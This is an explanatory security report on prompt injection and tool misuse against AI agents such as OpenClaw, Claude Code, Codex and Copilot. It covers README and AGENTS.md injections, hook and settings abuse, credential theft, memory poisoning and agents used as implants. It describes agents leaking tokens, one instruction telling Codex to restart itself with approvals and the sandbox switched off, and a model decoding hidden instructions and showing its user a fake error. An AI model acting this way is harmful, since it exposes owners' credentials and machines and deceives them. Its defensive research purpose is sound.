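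Writing to a file can be as dangerous as running a command if another program later executes the file. Many computers have a file of commands that run whenever the user opens a terminal. An attacker could get an agent that is allowed to edit files, but not to use the shell, to add a command to that file, and the command would run the next time the user opened a terminal.

Finally, an attacker can make the agent do far more work than the task needs and leave the owner to pay for it.

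### Running up the owner's bill

In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) built an OpenClaw skill that wastes its user's money while usually returning the right answer. According to the skill's instructions, a data provider requires a verification procedure before it releases the answer. The agent has to call the skill's script in several stages, each time supplying a complete list of numbers from 1 to some limit. If the agent abbreviates the list, it has to repeat the stage.

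The researchers tested the skill on a full OpenClaw installation with three models. The mildest version used 50 numbers and two stages, and the strongest used 2,000 numbers and five stages.

| Model | Cost of a normal request | Mildest attack | Strongest attack | Increase in input tokens, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $0.019 | $0.081 | $0.286 | 16.4 times |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.008 | $0.022 | $0.023 | 2.9 times |
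| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $0.187 | $0.800 | $1.011 (no correct answer) | 5.1 times |

These costs are upper bounds because they use list prices and ignore discounts for text the provider has recently processed. The baseline is a typical request rather than the same task without the verification, so the ratios only roughly measure what the attack adds. Results also varied between runs, and in one Gemini run that Dong and colleagues describe separately, the increase was 8.9 times.

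Most of the cost came from the agent loop, because each extra tool call makes the owner pay again for everything already in the context. The long lists were a smaller expense because the models wrote short scripts to generate them, and Gemini's output never exceeded 1,273 tokens. A limit on the length of the model's answers would barely have reduced the bill.

An extra dollar is a minor expense, but an unattended agent could incur it many times. If a scheduled task used the skill once an hour with Claude Sonnet 4.6, even the mildest version would add about $15 a day. Dong and colleagues did not test this because they kept scheduled runs switched off. They note that a chat window may show the repeated calls, whereas a scheduled run may show nothing until the owner checks the logs or the bill. The skill also contained instructions to display "Thinking....." in place of the details. A spending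 cap for each task would limit the damage even if nobody recognized the skill as malicious.

### How a repository steers a coding agent

Coding agents are especially exposed to tool misuse because they read strangers' repositories (project folders of code and documentation) and can run shell commands. An attacker can steer them from three places in a repository.

- **Documentation and source text** reach the model as tool results when the agent reads the files.
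- **Instruction files**, such as AGENTS.md for Codex and CLAUDE.md for Claude Code, contain guidance for agents working on the project. The harness loads them into the context as instructions.
- **Project settings** control the harness directly and can make it start programs without any decision by the model.

Developers can train a model to distrust commands in tool results. This helps with documentation, but less with instruction files, which the model is supposed to follow, and not at all with settings.

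### Documentation

Setting up a project normally means following its README, the file that explains how to install and use it. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026) reports a test in which researchers added a malicious step to 500 real README files. The step looked like routine setup but sent local files to an outside server. Agents using Claude, GPT and Gemini models carried it out about 84% of the time when it was a direct command. When the researchers put it in a document two links away from the README, the rate was about 91%.

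Fifteen people also each reviewed three of the files and flagged anything unusual. None identified the malicious step, and 40% of their reviews commented only on things like grammar. Reading the documentation first is therefore a weak safeguard, at least for people who don't know what to look for.

On 8 July 2026, the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, published an attack called "Friendly Fire" on agents that check other people's code for security flaws. Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf took a copy of geopy, a Python library for looking up map coordinates, and added a few files. In the README, they recommended running a script as a routine security check, and the script launched a malicious program. Since Claude Code often inspects a program before running it, the researchers put the source code of a harmless program with the same name beside the malicious one. They also copied some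 text from the harmless program into the malicious one so that the two would appear to match.

The user only had to ask the agent to test the folder's security. The agent found the script, judged it safe and ran it, which gave the attacker's program free access to the machine. The attack worked on Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and on Codex with GPT-5.5. Both ran on Linux without extensions, in modes that approve many commands automatically (auto mode in Claude Code, auto-review in Codex). The Hacker News' *Top AI Agents Built to Catch Malicious Code Can Be Tricked* (2026) points out that users have to switch these modes on.

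Milanov and Khlaaf wrote the files for Sonnet 4.6, but the files also worked unchanged on the other three models. In some runs, Opus 4.8 noticed that the program did not match its supposed source code and ran it anyway. The researchers say they repeated the attack "numerous times, with success" but give no success rate, so it is unclear how reliable the attack is or whether newer models resist it more often. Claude Code had caught a cruder attempt, in which the maintainer of the Java testing tool jqwik added an instruction for agents to delete its tests and code.

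The attack fell outside both vendors' rules for reporting vulnerabilities. Milanov and Khlaaf contacted the companies anyway, but their report mentions no reply, and no patch was available when they published it. They argue that no change to the models can fix the problem, and advise against letting an agent that can run arbitrary code read untrusted material.

Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI agrees that training won't remove the weakness, but he disputes that this rules out using AI for defensive security. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, he blames the common practice of giving one process untrusted data, the ability to run commands and access to sensitive systems. The evidence supports this narrower claim, since an agent that could only read geopy could have missed the malicious program but could not have run it.

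Two weeks earlier, Mozilla's 0DIN, which pays researchers for finding flaws in AI systems, had published an attack built from ordinary setup steps. In *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) asked Claude Code to get a newly copied project running. Claude Code installed the required packages, tried the program and got an error message that included the command for finishing the setup. It ran the command, which started a script that fetched a line of text from a DNS record and executed it. This gave the attacker remote control of the machine with the developer's permissions.

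The attacker kept the harmful command in a DNS record, outside the repository, and could change it at any time. A careful reviewer would still object to the script without seeing the command, because the script openly executes whatever it downloads. Hall and Engelbrecht therefore go too far when they conclude that no scanner or human reviewer would catch the attack. A developer who followed the setup notes by hand would have run the command too. Using an agent mainly removes the point at which she might have stopped to look at the script.

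Hall and Engelbrecht don't give the model version, the approval mode or the number of attempts, and they don't report a fix or any response from Anthropic. Their work shows that the route exists but doesn't measure how often it works.

A dangerous instruction can come from an honest author. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) quotes researchers who found that an instruction file from the software vendor Clerk contained a command for a package that did not exist in the registry. Anyone who registered that name could have supplied the code that agents installed.

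### Instruction files

An attacker who controls an instruction file can write commands openly, because the agent already treats the file's text as something to obey. Abutbul (2025) explains in *When Your Repo Starts Talking* that the chat agent in Microsoft's code editor VS Code added one such file, AGENTS.md, to every request. In his demonstration, a malicious copy made the agent email internal data out of the company during ordinary coding.

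Such a file can also arrive without a repository. NVIDIA's security testers found that a malicious package could plant an AGENTS.md file to steer Codex, though the attacker would already be running code on the machine. In October 2026, a planted file turned up on a real computer, in a place that any website can write to.

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* describes a customer's coding agent that was about to install function-color, a known malicious npm package. The instruction came from an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder, and nobody knew how the file had got there. Forever, which monitors AI agents, says it blocked the installation before any code ran.

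Forever then showed that a web page could have delivered the file. A page can start a download on its own and choose the file's name. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) describes tests by BleepingComputer in which Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved such a file without asking by default, although they showed a notification, while Brave asked first. The demonstration doesn't prove that the attacker used this route.

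To test the attack on Codex, Forever ran the attacker's file in an isolated virtual machine. For the attack to work, the user had to start Codex in the Downloads folder and give it a task of any kind. Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in a folder it trusts, but it trusts Downloads once the user has worked there. The file was a long, dull set of engineering guidelines with the harmful section near the end. Codex first added a supposed tool server to its settings, and the command for starting that server installed the package. Because those settings apply to the whole computer, every later Codex session would run the command again, in any project.

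The attack worked in more than 90% of attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026). Most of these runs used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator, and Forever ran the real package only once. Codex refused when a shorter file plainly asked it to install the package. The real damage might have been small because, as David notes, the campaign behind function-color delivers malware to Windows, whereas the planted file used a macOS program to start the installation.

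The attack on Claude Code succeeded less often. Forever wrote its own CLAUDE.md file, which presented a settings change as the setup for a company's internal gateway. The change sent Claude Code's requests, along with the user's login token, to the researchers' server instead of Anthropic's. This worked about half the time, and the researchers used a captured token to take over the account. In about a fifth of tests, they also ran code on the machine within the same session. The difference between 90% and 50% is weak evidence about any particular model, because Help Net Security names the products in these tests but not the models, and the two attacks had different goals.

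Forever found that about half of the companies it serves had at least one employee running a coding agent in the Downloads folder. The share of individual employees who do this is probably much lower.

The researchers argue that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows its instruction file is working as intended. They make users responsible for keeping agents out of Downloads and for reading any instruction file they did not write. But vendors could change the harness to ignore instruction files in Downloads, ask the user about each new one, or prevent the agent from editing its own settings. Any of these changes would have interrupted the attack on Codex.

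### Settings that start programs

An attacker who uses project settings may not have to persuade the model at all. Claude Code lets a team keep shared settings in the repository, so everyone who copies the project gets the same configuration. In *Caught in the Hook* (February 2026), Donenfeld and Vanunu of the security company Check Point described three ways they had found to abuse these shared settings.

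The first used hooks, commands that the harness runs automatically at set points, such as the start of a session. The second used settings that approve a project's MCP servers in advance, so the harness runs their startup commands. The third redirected requests meant for Anthropic to another server. In each case, the victim had to copy a malicious repository and start Claude Code in it.

| Flaw | What else the user had to do | Reported to Anthropic | Fixed |
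|---|---|---|---|
| Hooks | Accept the dialog asking whether she trusted the folder | 21 July 2025 | 26 August 2025 |
| MCP servers | Nothing; the command ran while the dialog was still open | 3 September 2025 | 22 September 2025 |
| Redirected requests | Nothing; the API key left before she answered the dialog | 28 October 2025 | 28 December 2025 |

The choice of model made no difference, because the harness acted before the model had any role. ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Claude Code Could Enable Remote Code Execution* rates the severity of the first two flaws at 8.7 out of 10 and the third at 5.3. That score may understate the third flaw's severity for a team, since a stolen key could give access to files that colleagues had uploaded to a shared workspace. Anthropic's service blocked downloads of uploaded files but allowed downloads of files that Claude had created. Donenfeld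 and Vanunu therefore had Claude copy an uploaded file and then downloaded the copy, which was also tool misuse.

Anthropic fixed all three flaws before Check Point published them. For hooks, it made the warning clearer. For the other two, Claude Code now waits for the user to accept the dialog before it starts a project's servers or sends any requests. These fixes protect someone who reads the warning and declines, but a user who wants to work on the project has to accept. According to Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier*, Forever's attack on Claude Code used the same setting as the third flaw, but an injected instruction made the agent write the setting itself.

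### Who approves a command

In the more restrictive modes of Claude Code and Codex, the harness shows the user a command and waits for her answer. She knows what she asked for, but she sees only the text of the command, and after dozens of requests she may stop reading them. In the automatic modes, a classifier, itself an AI model, checks each command and refers only the risky ones to her. This lets her start a long task and walk away, but it also means that an attacker only has to get a command past the classifier.

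Milanov and Khlaaf did not run Friendly Fire with manual approval, so they can't say how many users would have stopped it. Someone who has just asked for security testing would have good reason to approve a script called security.sh. A person has an advantage when she has information the classifier lacks, for example that sorting her Downloads folder should never involve installing a package.

Neither judge can see everything a command will do. In the 0DIN attack, the command that finished the setup looked ordinary, and the harmful part arrived only after that command had started. Hall and Engelbrecht want agents to show the contents of any script a command will run, along with anything that script downloads. This would expose careless attackers, but whoever controls the DNS record could supply harmless text for the check and a different command a moment later. A sandbox doesn't depend on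 predicting a command's behaviour, because it limits what the command can reach once it runs.

An attacker can also try to remove the check that approves an agent's commands. David reports that the AGENTS.md file from October contained an instruction for Codex to start a second copy of itself with approvals and the sandbox switched off. A harness that requires approval for risky commands therefore also has to require it before the agent starts another agent or changes its own settings, even if the command looks routine.

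## Credential theft and lasting control of an agent

An attacker who misuses an agent's tools needs the agent to be running and to follow his instructions. If he steals one of the agent's credentials, he can use it later from his own computer. If he changes something that the harness loads in every session, he can keep steering the agent long after its owner has deleted the email that carried his instructions.

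### Where the credentials are

An agent's credentials end up in several places, some better protected than others.

| Place | What is there | Why it is exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variables (named values that a program receives when it starts) | Keys for model providers and other services | Programs that the agent starts usually inherit them |
| Settings files | API keys and chat tokens | OpenClaw's settings file is unencrypted, and the agent can read it |
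| Browser profile | Cookies that keep the owner logged in | An agent that controls the browser can use these logins |
| Keychain or password manager | Passwords and long-lived tokens | The contents are encrypted, but programs that the owner has approved can get them |
| Context, memory and logs | Any secret that the owner typed or a tool returned | The harness sends the context to the model and may also save it to disk |

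In *Phishing the agent*, Kirk and Daly (2026) describe tests of OpenClaw at Okta, which sells login and identity management. When they asked the agent to set up a scheduled task on X, it asked for the account's login details in a Telegram chat. Chats with Telegram bots are not end-to-end encrypted, so Telegram and anyone else with access to the chat could read the password.

Many services offer a safer method called OAuth. The owner logs in on the service's own site and approves a list of permissions, and the program receives a token instead of her password. Steinberger's command-line tool for Google accounts uses OAuth. It stores a refresh token in the Mac's keychain, and a program exchanges this token for short-lived access tokens. The owner can revoke the refresh token without changing her password, and it carries only the permissions she approved.

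For a thief, though, a stolen session token can be more useful than a password. When the owner logs in to a website with her password and a code from her phone, the site gives her browser a session token. The browser sends it with every later request to show that she has already logged in. Someone who copies the token can often use her account without the password or the code. Changing the password may not lock the thief out unless the site also ends existing sessions. Some sites reduce this risk by tying the token to one device or asking for a new login when a connection looks unusual.

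Kirk and Daly saw an agent itself try to copy session tokens. The test computer was logged in to X, but OpenClaw had opened a separate Chrome profile without that login. When they suggested copying the cookies from the logged-in browser into the other one, the agent agreed and tried, but the attempt failed for technical reasons.

### Persuading the agent to reveal a secret

In June 2026 the browser security company LayerX published an attack called BioShocking, after the video game *BioShock*. The user asks a browser agent to solve a puzzle on a web page. The puzzle rewards wrong answers, such as 2 + 2 = 5, so the agent learns that it has to break the usual rules to win. The last step is to open another page and copy its text. That page redirects to a repository belonging to the user's employer on GitHub, where the user is already logged in. The agent copies the SSH login details there and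 gives them to the attacker as its answer.

The attack worked on all six products LayerX tested: five browsers (OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet, Fellou, Genspark and Sigma) and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome. According to The Hacker News (2026), none of the agents flagged the last step as something it should refuse.

LayerX argues that the game made the agents stop applying their safety rules. This is plausible, but LayerX reports no comparison with a page that asked for the same text without a game. The redirect may also have contributed, because the agent had accepted the task before it could see where the link led. LayerX also does not say how many attempts it made, and the credentials were in an unencrypted file that the researchers had planted.

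LayerX reported the attack to Anthropic in January 2026 and to the other vendors in October 2025, so the original tests used older versions of the products. OpenAI fixed the problem, and Anthropic's patch failed. Perplexity closed the report, and the other three companies didn't answer. LayerX recommends that browser agents ask users before reading data from sites where they are logged in. This would have interrupted the attack even if the model still treated the task as a game.

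Agents sometimes reveal secrets without being asked. Kirk and Daly built a website for an imaginary pie business and told an agent to fill in its enquiry form. The agent put its entire credential store, including passwords, an API key and a GitHub token, into the email address field. It was running dolphin-mistral:7b, a small model without the usual safety training, so the result is weak evidence about large commercial models.

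Better models can fail too. In another of the Okta tests, an agent posted the refresh token for a test Gmail account in Telegram when asked for it. It correctly warned that this was unsafe and that the user should revoke the token, but only after posting it.

### Taking over the account that commands the agent

Kirk and Daly also tested what happens when an attacker has taken over the owner's Telegram account. They assumed the owner controlled OpenClaw from Telegram and had given it full access to her computer, including the keychain. The model was Claude Sonnet 4.6.

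The attacker asked the agent to fetch an OAuth token but not to show it in Telegram, saying that would be a security risk. The agent praised this caution and displayed the token in a terminal window on the owner's computer. The attacker then reset the conversation, which removed any record of the token from the context. Finally, he asked for a screenshot of the desktop, and the agent posted one in the chat with the token visible.

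Each request looked reasonable by itself, and the reset removed the information the model would have needed to connect them. The agent was new and had nothing in its long-term memory. An older agent might have kept a note about the token, but an attacker with the owner's authority could have had it deleted.

Training a model to distrust tool results doesn't help here, because the attacker's messages appear to come from the owner. In a similar test with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an agent fetched a Wi-Fi password from the keychain and sent it to the attacker through a Telegram bot. The user had earlier chosen "always allow" for certain keychain items, so no approval request appeared.

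Kirk and Daly give no success rates, and report that agents using Claude often noticed suspicious requests, especially after repeated attempts. They conclude that companies should centrally control what agents can access, which is also what Okta sells. Even so, they are right in their basic argument that an agent cannot reveal a secret it never had. Credential brokers apply this idea by using a secret on the agent's behalf without showing it to the model.

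### Copying the files

Ordinary password-stealing malware can take an agent's credentials without involving the model. The stealer in Microsoft's Agent Framework package worked this way. OpenClaw stores its settings, sessions and memory in documented locations, so a criminal only has to add those folders to the ones his malware searches.

File permissions keep out other users of the computer, but not malware that runs with the owner's permissions. The session logs and memory files would also help a thief impersonate the owner, because they can show whom she trusts and how she writes to those people.

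### Agents in GitHub workflows

Some of the best evidence on credential theft comes from agents that run on GitHub Actions. This service starts automatic jobs, called workflows, in response to events in a repository, such as a new issue (a bug report or request) or pull request (a proposed change). Projects use agents in these workflows to review code and sort issues, as Cline did. The workflow usually holds a key for the model and a token for the repository, and strangers write much of the text the agent reads.

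In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan, working with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, published attacks on three such agents. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* lists them as Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. Guan's account, reposted by ThreatCluster as *Comment And Control* (2026), explains how the first two published their keys in GitHub comments. The attacker could read the stolen keys on the project's page, so he didn't need a server of his own.

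Copilot was harder to attack, because GitHub had added three protections around the model. It removed secrets from the environment of the agent's shell, scanned outgoing changes for text that looked like a token, and limited which sites the agent could contact. Guan got past all three:

- The secrets were still in the environments of other programs on the same machine, including the harness and an MCP server, and the shell could inspect those programs.
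- The agent encoded the secrets, so the scanner did not recognize them.
- It then sent them out in a pull request on GitHub, a site that it had to be able to reach.

A maintainer, someone who runs the project, had to assign the issue to Copilot. But Guan had hidden the instructions in a part of the issue that GitHub doesn't display, so the maintainer would have seen only an innocent request.

Anthropic rated the flaw in its tool 9.4 out of 10 for severity but said it had not designed the tool to withstand prompt injection. It blocked one of the commands involved, though Guan points out that another command gives the same result. GitHub first closed his report, then reopened it and described the problem as a known limitation of its design. The three companies paid him $100, $1,337 and $500. The attacks do not work on every repository, because GitHub by default withholds secrets from workflows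 started by a pull request from an outsider's copy of the project. Some maintainers change this setting.

A larger Johns Hopkins study, *Comment and Control* (Fendley, Liu and colleagues, 2026), followed in May. The researchers built JAW, a program that looks for workflows an outsider could hijack. JAW first works out which event would start the agent. It then traces where the outsider's text appears in the context and tests which tools the agent can use. Finally, a language model writes an injection and revises it after each failure. The researchers ran these attacks on private copies of the repositories, using fake secrets.

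Of 112,568 workflows from active projects, JAW identified 4,174 (3.7%) as hijackable. In the cases Fendley and colleagues describe, the usual result was a leaked credential. There are far fewer separate flaws than hijackable workflows, because many workflows use the same ready-made component. The findings covered 15 widely used components, including official ones for Claude Code and Gemini CLI.

The study also tested which information an attacker needs. In nine combinations of workflow and model, JAW got past every defence after an average of 2.3 to 6 attempts. JAW failed in eight of the nine when the researchers withheld what would trigger the agent, and in four when they withheld only which tools were usable. The attack therefore depended heavily on knowledge of the particular workflow, most of which an attacker can get for an open-source project by reading public files. The models tested,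 such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025, so newer ones may take more attempts.

*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026), a separate study, confirmed 496 vulnerabilities in 13,392 workflows that used agents. This ratio is also 3.7%, but the match seems to be a coincidence. The Johns Hopkins sample appears to include workflows without agents, so its rate among workflows with agents would be higher. The two studies also used different methods to judge exploitability.

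Openly asking for a secret works less well. *GitInject* (2026) reports that agents using Claude and Gemini did not obey an issue that posed as a security audit and requested the repository token. Its attack on Codex relied on a standard setup step that writes this token to a file in the project folder, where the sandbox let the agent read it. A single setting prevents that but doesn't protect secrets stored elsewhere. For broader protection, Fendley and colleagues recommend letting only authorized people start the agent, giving it only the credentials it needs, and limiting where it can publish text.

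### What a thief can do with a stolen key

A thief with a key for a model provider can run requests at the owner's expense. Because the key is valid, the provider may have no reason to object until the usage looks strange. If an agent has posted the key in a public comment, as Google's agent did in Guan's test, anyone who finds it can do the same. A spending limit caps the owner's bill, but the thief can still spend up to that limit.

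Cloud credentials can be far more damaging. According to Pentera, a security-testing company, a developer's computer may hold SSH keys, cloud logins, tokens for the systems that build and release software, and a terminal history full of server names. Depending on their permissions, the credentials may let a thief read a company's stored data, start machines at its expense or change its products.

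A thief who steals a token with write access to a repository can add malicious code to software that other people install, or plant an instruction file that steers their coding agents. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) covers AgentHopper, a December 2025 demonstration in which malicious instructions spread between coding assistants through repositories.

A thief can use some stolen credentials for longer than others. The token GitHub automatically creates for a workflow normally expires when the job ends, so the thief has to use it quickly. An API key or personal access token may work for months, or until someone revokes it. The credentials Guan extracted from Copilot included a workflow token and a personal access token.

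### Instructions that return in every session

An attacker can also keep control by leaving instructions where the agent will read them again. With the personal agent, a poisoned memory could work like this:

1. The owner asks the agent to summarize a web page. Hidden text on the page claims that she wants copies of all invoices sent to her accountant, and gives an address that belongs to the attacker.
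2. The model takes this for a preference worth remembering and writes it to the memory file.
3. The session ends. The web page is no longer in the context, but the note remains on disk.
4. In the next session, the harness loads the note along with the owner's real preferences. Unless the harness recorded where the note came from, the model has no way to tell them apart.
5. Weeks later, she asks the agent to file the plumber's invoice, and it also sends a copy to the attacker.

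Brodt and colleagues call this retrieval-independent persistence, because the agent reads the text again no matter what the owner asks about. In retrieval-dependent persistence, the text stays in an email, a document or a calendar entry, and the agent reads it again only when a search finds it. This is less reliable for the attacker, but it doesn't require getting the agent to save anything.

According to Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), an injection can also plant false information in a browser agent's chat history without the user noticing, and this may influence her later decisions.

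### Pentera's attack through synced preferences

Pentera showed that an attacker can poison an agent from a different computer. Its testers had broken into a platform that collects customers' mailboxes, which gave them access to thousands of live inboxes. Someone who controls a person's mailbox can often log in to that person's Claude account by requesting a login link by email.

The testers then edited the account's personal preferences, a text field where users tell Claude how to behave. Anthropic copies these preferences to every device that uses the account. The testers encoded their instructions, so anyone who looked at the field would have seen a meaningless block of characters.

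When the victim next opened the Claude Desktop app and asked an ordinary question, the model also followed the hidden instructions. It checked whether she had an extension that could run commands on her computer, such as Desktop Commander. If she did, it ran the attacker's command. If not, it showed her a fake error message with directions for installing the extension, and ran the command after she installed it. Pentera doesn't report which model it used or how often the attack worked.

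Pentera reported this to Anthropic in November 2025. Anthropic replied that the report fell outside its vulnerability programme because preferences and connectors can run code through the app by design. It added that it was already planning improvements. Pentera likewise writes that the model "didn't do anything wrong". That seems too generous, since the model decoded a concealed instruction and then deceived its user with a false error. The app could also have warned her that someone had changed her preferences from another device.

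### Agents as remote-control implants

An implant is a program that lets an attacker send new commands to a computer they have already broken into. Attackers normally have to install one, and antivirus software may recognize it. Pentera's testers made Claude Desktop work as an implant. Claude contacted their server at every interaction, downloaded their commands and ran them. The testers could change the commands at any time without accessing the victim's account again.

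A compromised agent is harder to detect than ordinary malware, because the program is legitimate, its owner installed it, and agents normally fetch text from the internet and run commands all day. Pentera advises companies to monitor changes to an assistant's settings and look for unusual programs it starts, which would be more useful than checking whether the assistant is genuine.

Control of this kind is rare in the published cases. Only two of the 36 cases that Brodt and colleagues collected involved a channel kept open through the model itself. In the first, from October 2024, an attacker stored instructions in ChatGPT's memory that made it repeatedly check GitHub for new instructions. In the second, from January 2026, Microsoft Copilot kept fetching new prompts from a server during a session.

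Other attackers used a single prompt injection to make an agent install conventional malware, then controlled the computer through the malware. This is more reliable because malware carries out each command exactly, whereas a model may refuse a command, misinterpret it or reveal it to the agent's owner.

Malware can also hide inside the agent's own software. Claude Cowork runs its agent in a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose disk is stored as a file on the user's Mac. Rapid7 describes a flaw in which Claude Desktop checked that this file existed and had the right version marker, but not whether someone had altered its contents. Malware running under the user's account could change the file once, and its code would then run every time the virtual machine started, with access to any folders shared with the virtual machine. The flaw could only help an attacker keep access, because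 they already had to be running code on the Mac to use it. Versions of Claude Desktop after 1.2278.0 fix the flaw.

### Promptware

Brodt and colleagues propose the word "promptware" for prompts that work like malware. They divide an attack into seven stages, adapting the "kill chain" that security staff use to describe conventional break-ins.

| Stage | What it means for an agent |
|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's text enters the context |
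| Privilege escalation | A jailbreak gets the model to do something it would normally refuse |
| Reconnaissance | The model finds out which files, tools and accounts it can reach |
| Persistence | The instructions survive into later sessions |
| Command and control | The attacker can send new instructions |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, programs or people |
| Actions on objective | The agent steals data, moves money or does other damage |

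Attackers can skip or combine stages. For example, the marketing email that hid a contract deadline didn't need a jailbreak, because marking a message as read doesn't break any safety rule.

The model is useful mainly because it shows defenders more places to stop an attack. Even if a filter misses an injection, a harness that requires the owner's approval before saving anything to memory can keep the attack from lasting, and a block on fetching new instructions can prevent remote control.

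Brodt and colleagues also argue that attacks have become more elaborate. None of the three cases from 2023 went through four or more stages, compared with seven of the 12 from 2024 and 15 of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026. (These add up to 22, although the paper's abstract says "at least twenty-one".) No case went through more than five stages. The share with four or more rose only modestly after 2024, from 58% to 71%, and the number of cases is small. The researchers chose prominent examples, many of them demonstrations by other researchers, so the trend is better evidence of what is possible than of what criminals usually do.

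### Recovering an agent

Once an attacker has had control of an agent, the owner needs to do more than delete the malicious email. She should first stop the harness and disconnect the computer, then copy the logs and memory files somewhere safe, because she will need them to find out what happened. She shouldn't ask the agent to do the clean-up, since it may still be following the attacker's instructions.

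Next, she should use a different device to secure her accounts, starting with her email. In Pentera's attack, an intruder who still had access to the mailbox could have requested another login link. She then needs to secure the chat account she uses to command the agent and her account with the model provider. For each account, she should change the password and end all existing sessions.

She also has to revoke the agent's keys and tokens at the services that issued them. A key deleted from a settings file still works for anyone who has a copy. It is safest to replace every credential the agent could reach, including any she typed into a chat, because the logs may not show everything that malware copied. She should put the new ones only on a clean computer. A thief may also have used an old key to create another user, key or machine in a cloud account, and these can keep working after she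 revokes the original.

She can restore the agent's memory from a copy made before the attack or start with an empty file. Deleting suspicious lines is less reliable, because a false note about an accountant's address looks like any other preference. The same applies to skills, MCP settings, instruction files, scheduled tasks and preferences stored in the provider's account. If the attacker ran commands on the computer, she should also reinstall the operating system. Brodt and colleagues discuss resetting memory routinely. This limits how long a hidden instruction can survive, but an agent that keeps losing its owner's preferences is much less useful.

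Finally, she needs to check what the agent wrote elsewhere: sent mail, calendar entries, shared documents, comments and code. In March 2024, researchers demonstrated an email worm called Morris II, which spread between assistants through outgoing mail, much like the self-forwarding message that Greshake and colleagues had tested. Its instructions also stayed in the stored mail, so a search could bring them back into an assistant's context. If she rebuilds her agent but leaves such messages in her mailbox, they could infect it again the next time she asks about the plumber.

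## Attacks on self-hosted agent software

Owners of personal agents want to reach them from their phones, browsers and chat apps, so the harness is also a network service, with the usual security weaknesses. OpenClaw is the best-documented example.

### The gateway and its trusted operator

OpenClaw's gateway waits for connections on port 18789 (a port is a number that identifies one service on a machine). Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) explains that the gateway checks logins, manages chat sessions, stores the settings and runs the agent. The owner can also connect other devices, such as a phone or a second computer, as "nodes". The gateway can run commands, use the camera or read contacts on a node, so an intruder who gets into the gateway may reach those devices too.

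The owner manages the agent through the control page, a web page that the gateway serves on the same port. According to OpenClaw's *Control UI (browser)*, her options there include chatting with the agent, reading logs, installing skills, editing settings and changing which commands need approval. Her browser logs in by sending a password or an access token, a long random string that works like a password. A new browser or device also needs a one-time approval, called pairing, but the gateway automatically approves browsers that connect directly from its own machine.

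Chat messages arrive through the messaging company, so the sender needs no token. On most channels, the gateway answers an unknown sender with a pairing code and ignores the message, according to OpenClaw's *Security*. In group chats, it responds only if the group is approved, and usually only when someone mentions the agent. A few workplace channels accept everyone in the workspace.

OpenClaw is designed for gateways with one trusted operator, or a team whose members trust one another. Anyone who logs in with the shared token gets full control, even if their program requests narrower rights. By default, an agent outside a sandbox can also read the conversations of every other agent on the gateway. The project advises people who do not trust one another to use separate gateways, ideally on separate machines. This design is reasonable for one person's assistant, but if the gateway wrongly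 identifies a stranger as the owner, the stranger gets all of the owner's powers.

### A gateway open to the internet

On an ordinary installation, the gateway listens only on the loopback address, 127.0.0.1 or "localhost", which only programs on the same machine can reach. An owner who wants to use the control page from elsewhere can expose it like this:

1. She changes a setting so that the gateway listens on all of the machine's network addresses, written as 0.0.0.0.
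2. No firewall blocks the port, so anyone on the internet can connect.
3. She has switched off the login, perhaps because it was a nuisance at home. A stranger who finds the control page can now read her agent's history, change its settings and give it orders.

Attackers find open ports by scanning the whole internet. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) reports that 9,993 IP addresses were probing port 18789 on 31 March, and that the monitoring company GreyNoise classed 3,282 of them as malicious. Other software also uses this port, so not all of the probes were aimed at OpenClaw.

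Some hosting arrangements require the change in step 1. The guide from the hosting company E2B, for example, has users set the software to listen on 0.0.0.0 with a token. OpenClaw also listens on 0.0.0.0 by default when it runs in a container (a packaged copy of a program with its own isolated network), because otherwise nothing outside the container could connect to it. OpenClaw's *Network exposure* warns that traffic to a port published by Docker, which is container software, can bypass the machine's ordinary firewall rules.

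Sources disagree about which network addresses OpenClaw listens on by default, possibly because the default is different in containers. Bitdefender and SiliconANGLE (2026), reporting research by the security rating company SecurityScorecard, wrote that OpenClaw listens on all addresses. *OpenClaw in the Wild*, by the internet-scanning company Censys, describes local listening as the default. According to the current documentation, OpenClaw listens locally in ordinary installations and on all addresses in containers.

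The current version makes step 3 hard to do by accident. The gateway will not start on a non-loopback address without a login, and it rejects blank passwords and the example tokens from its own documentation. The setup program generates a token even for loopback. OpenClaw recommends leaving the gateway on loopback and connecting remotely through an SSH tunnel (an encrypted link to the machine) or the private network service Tailscale.

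### A proxy that makes strangers look local

An owner can expose a gateway that listens only on loopback by putting a reverse proxy in front of it. A reverse proxy accepts visitors' connections and forwards them to another program, often on the same machine. People use one to add encryption or a convenient web address.

1. A stranger connects to the proxy over the internet.
2. The proxy opens its own connection to the gateway at 127.0.0.1. It normally records the stranger's address in a header, a line of information attached to the request.
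3. If the gateway checks only where the connection came from, it finds a program on its own machine and gives the stranger privileges meant for the owner, such as automatic pairing.

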